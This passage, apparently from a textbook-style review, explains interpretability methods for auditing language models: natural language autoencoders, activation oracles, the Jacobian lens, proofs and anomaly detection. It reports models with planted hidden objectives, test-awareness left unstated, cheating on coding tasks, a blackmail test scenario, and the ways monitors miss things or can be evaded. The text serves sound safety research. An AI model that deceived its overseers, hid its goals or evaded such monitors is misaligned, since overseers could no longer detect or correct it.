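Other researchers try to translate activations directly into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that needs no dictionary. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, uses three copies of the model that researchers want to study:

1. The target model reads a text, and researchers record the activation of one token at a middle or late layer.
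2. The verbalizer receives this activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long.
3. The reconstructor, which uses only the earlier layers of its copy, reads the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and also adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error.

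If the verbalizer writes two descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor's squared errors are 0.2 and 0.4, training makes descriptions like the first one more likely. An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense, so the researchers first trained it on summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5. At that stage the NLA typically explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%.

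The two copies could develop a private code, so a description could allow accurate reconstruction without being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

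NLAs have already helped with real audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where it answered in Russian, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated response, and they later found such examples. This is a good example of catching an unexpected problem, because auditors would have struggled to think of the right question in advance.

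In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the descriptions also showed signs that it knew it was being tested, though it never said so in its answers. These signs appeared 16% of the time, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

In the auditing game, AI auditors with an NLA found the hidden objective in 12–15% of attempts without seeing the training data that planted it. With other interpretability tools, they succeeded less than 3% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained both the NLA and a dictionary on general data. The dictionary had entries for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the objective behind them. The NLA may have had an advantage because its verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model and so already had the planted knowledge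 in its weights. The choice of layer also mattered, since explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular habits but not the reward models that the habits were meant to score well with.

A 13% success rate is useful for finding a hidden objective, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that there isn't one. If an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and an NLA never gives a false positive, one failed attempt lowers that probability only to about 8.8%. Twenty failed attempts would lower it to about 0.7% if they were independent, but they would all use the same NLA on the same layer, so they could all miss the same thing.

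A description can even omit something the model has openly written. In a test that tempts Claude to blackmail an engineer, Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the NLA to tokens right next to such statements, the descriptions did not mention the suspicion. The information may have been in other tokens or layers, but an auditor reading only those descriptions would have missed it.

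The descriptions also contain invented details. For a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, one description quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred on neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Further training did not noticeably reduce the rate of false claims. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but can't check claims about what the model was thinking that way. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might infer a likely thought that the activation doesn't contain.

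An NLA may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a planted trigger may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other tools can detect it. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would also mean generating about 5 million tokens, so auditors have to choose which parts of a long transcript to examine.

### Activation oracles

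An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about a model's activations, such as whether that model has detected that it is being tested. To train an oracle, researchers need activations paired with questions whose answers they already know. For example, they might instruct a model to bring up quantum mechanics, record an activation later in the conversation, and train the oracle to answer questions about what the model will discuss.

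An oracle is more convenient than an NLA for an auditor with a specific question, but its answers depend on the wording. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded their questions, the oracles' scores shifted by as much as 10%. The oracles also confidently made things up. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one gave an unrelated explanation about making a brand name memorable. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks a user is Russian, the oracle can also guess from the question without using the activation. An NLA gets no such hint, so a description that mentions Russian is stronger evidence.

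Suppose an oracle answers "no" when an auditor asks whether a model is deceiving its user. This would be strong evidence only if the oracle almost always answered "yes" when a model was deceiving its user. Measuring that would require activations from models known to be strategically deceptive, and researchers don't yet have suitable examples. Even a perfect oracle would describe only the activations that auditors showed it.

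### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a cheaper method that does not require a second language model. The Jacobian lens uses the model's own vocabulary as its list. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in a token's activation would affect the model's final-layer activations, both at that token and at later ones. Averaging these effects over 1,000 texts gives a matrix J. They then multiply an activation h by J and by W, the weights that the model uses to turn final activations into scores for possible next tokens. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is

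scores = W(Jh)

The highest-scoring words are those that the activation makes the model more likely to output at some point, whether or not it ever does.

A small example shows what J adds. Suppose activations have two numbers, and the model's output weights are (1, 0) for "fake" and (0, 1) for "real". On average, the later layers swap the two numbers. An older method, the logit lens, applies the output weights directly, so it would read the activation (1, 3) as "real", with a score of 3 against 1 for "fake". Multiplying by J first applies the swap, which gives (3, 1), so "fake" scores 3 and "real" scores 1.

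Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test of whether the model uses what the lens shows. Claude had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

The lens was also used on the model from the auditing game. "Reward" and "bias" were among the 25 highest-scoring words at the start of its responses to all kinds of prompt, including simple arithmetic, but never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. In another model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "fake", "fraud" and "secretly" appeared on ordinary coding requests. But Gurnee and colleagues also found many of these words after the model had trained on documents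 about cheating and before reinforcement learning had taught it to cheat. The words are therefore a good reason to investigate a model, but they don't show by themselves that it intends to deceive.

The absence of such words is weaker evidence. The lens can show only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words that a reader must connect. The patterns it reads also account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and routine skills can bypass them. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude was processing a Spanish passage, the model said the language was French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. If training had made deception equally automatic, the lens might not show it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient, or that every sophisticated plan must appear in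 it.

Nanda reached a similar view in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He expects the lens to be good at suggesting hypotheses, but to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He and two colleagues reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. Their tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of their own errors or because the model was weaker. The lens takes little data to build, since ten texts work almost as well as 1,000, and developers could use it on far more transcripts than they could an NLA. Training a model against the lens or any similar tool can teach the model to evade it.

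### Proofs and anomaly detection

Two other approaches do not require anyone to read a list of features. One is to prove a statement about the model mathematically. A proof can cover every input, including untested ones, so it could support the kind of verdict that enumerative safety was meant to provide. The simplest proof would run the model on every possible input, but there are far too many. A compact proof uses knowledge of how the model works to cover many inputs at once. For example, if a score is 2a − b, and a and b always lie between 0 and 1, we can show that the score never exceeds 2 without trying any particular values of a and b.

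In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues used this approach to prove minimum accuracies for small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. They compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the model. More accurate explanations also let them prove higher minimum accuracies. Their main obstacle was that small unexplained errors compound. If an explanation is off by 0.01 at one layer, and each of the next ten layers could double the error, a proof must allow for an error of about 10 at the end. Reconstruction error would be an even greater problem for a proof than for an ordinary audit, because the proof must assume the worst case.

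A proof also needs an exact statement. "The model picks the largest number" is easy to write as a formula, but nobody has a formula for "the model never deliberately deceives anyone". Developers might prove something narrower, such as a limit on how often a model produces a certain string, but a model could deceive people without producing that string.

In mechanistic anomaly detection, which the Alignment Research Center proposed in 2022, researchers record a model's internal activity on inputs where they trust its behaviour, then flag any new input on which the model seems to produce its answer in a different way. They don't have to define deception to do this. Suppose some internal measurement averages 10 on the trusted inputs, with a standard deviation of 1. If it reaches 16 on a new input, a detector can flag that input even if nobody knows what the measurement represents. The detector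 could therefore catch a secret trigger the first time someone used it.

David Johnston, Nora Belrose and colleagues tested various detectors in 2025 on language models with planted quirks, such as giving wrong answers when a particular name appears in the prompt. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. A harmless input can also look unusual, for example because it is in a rare language, so someone still has to investigate the alarms.

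This approach depends on the trusted inputs being free of deception. If the model was already deceiving people on them, a detector would classify the deception as normal. A model that cooperates only because cooperation is useful, as in Hubinger's example, would be especially hard to catch. It might use the same reasoning when it cooperates and when it stops, so its internal activity might not look unusual when it turns against its overseers.
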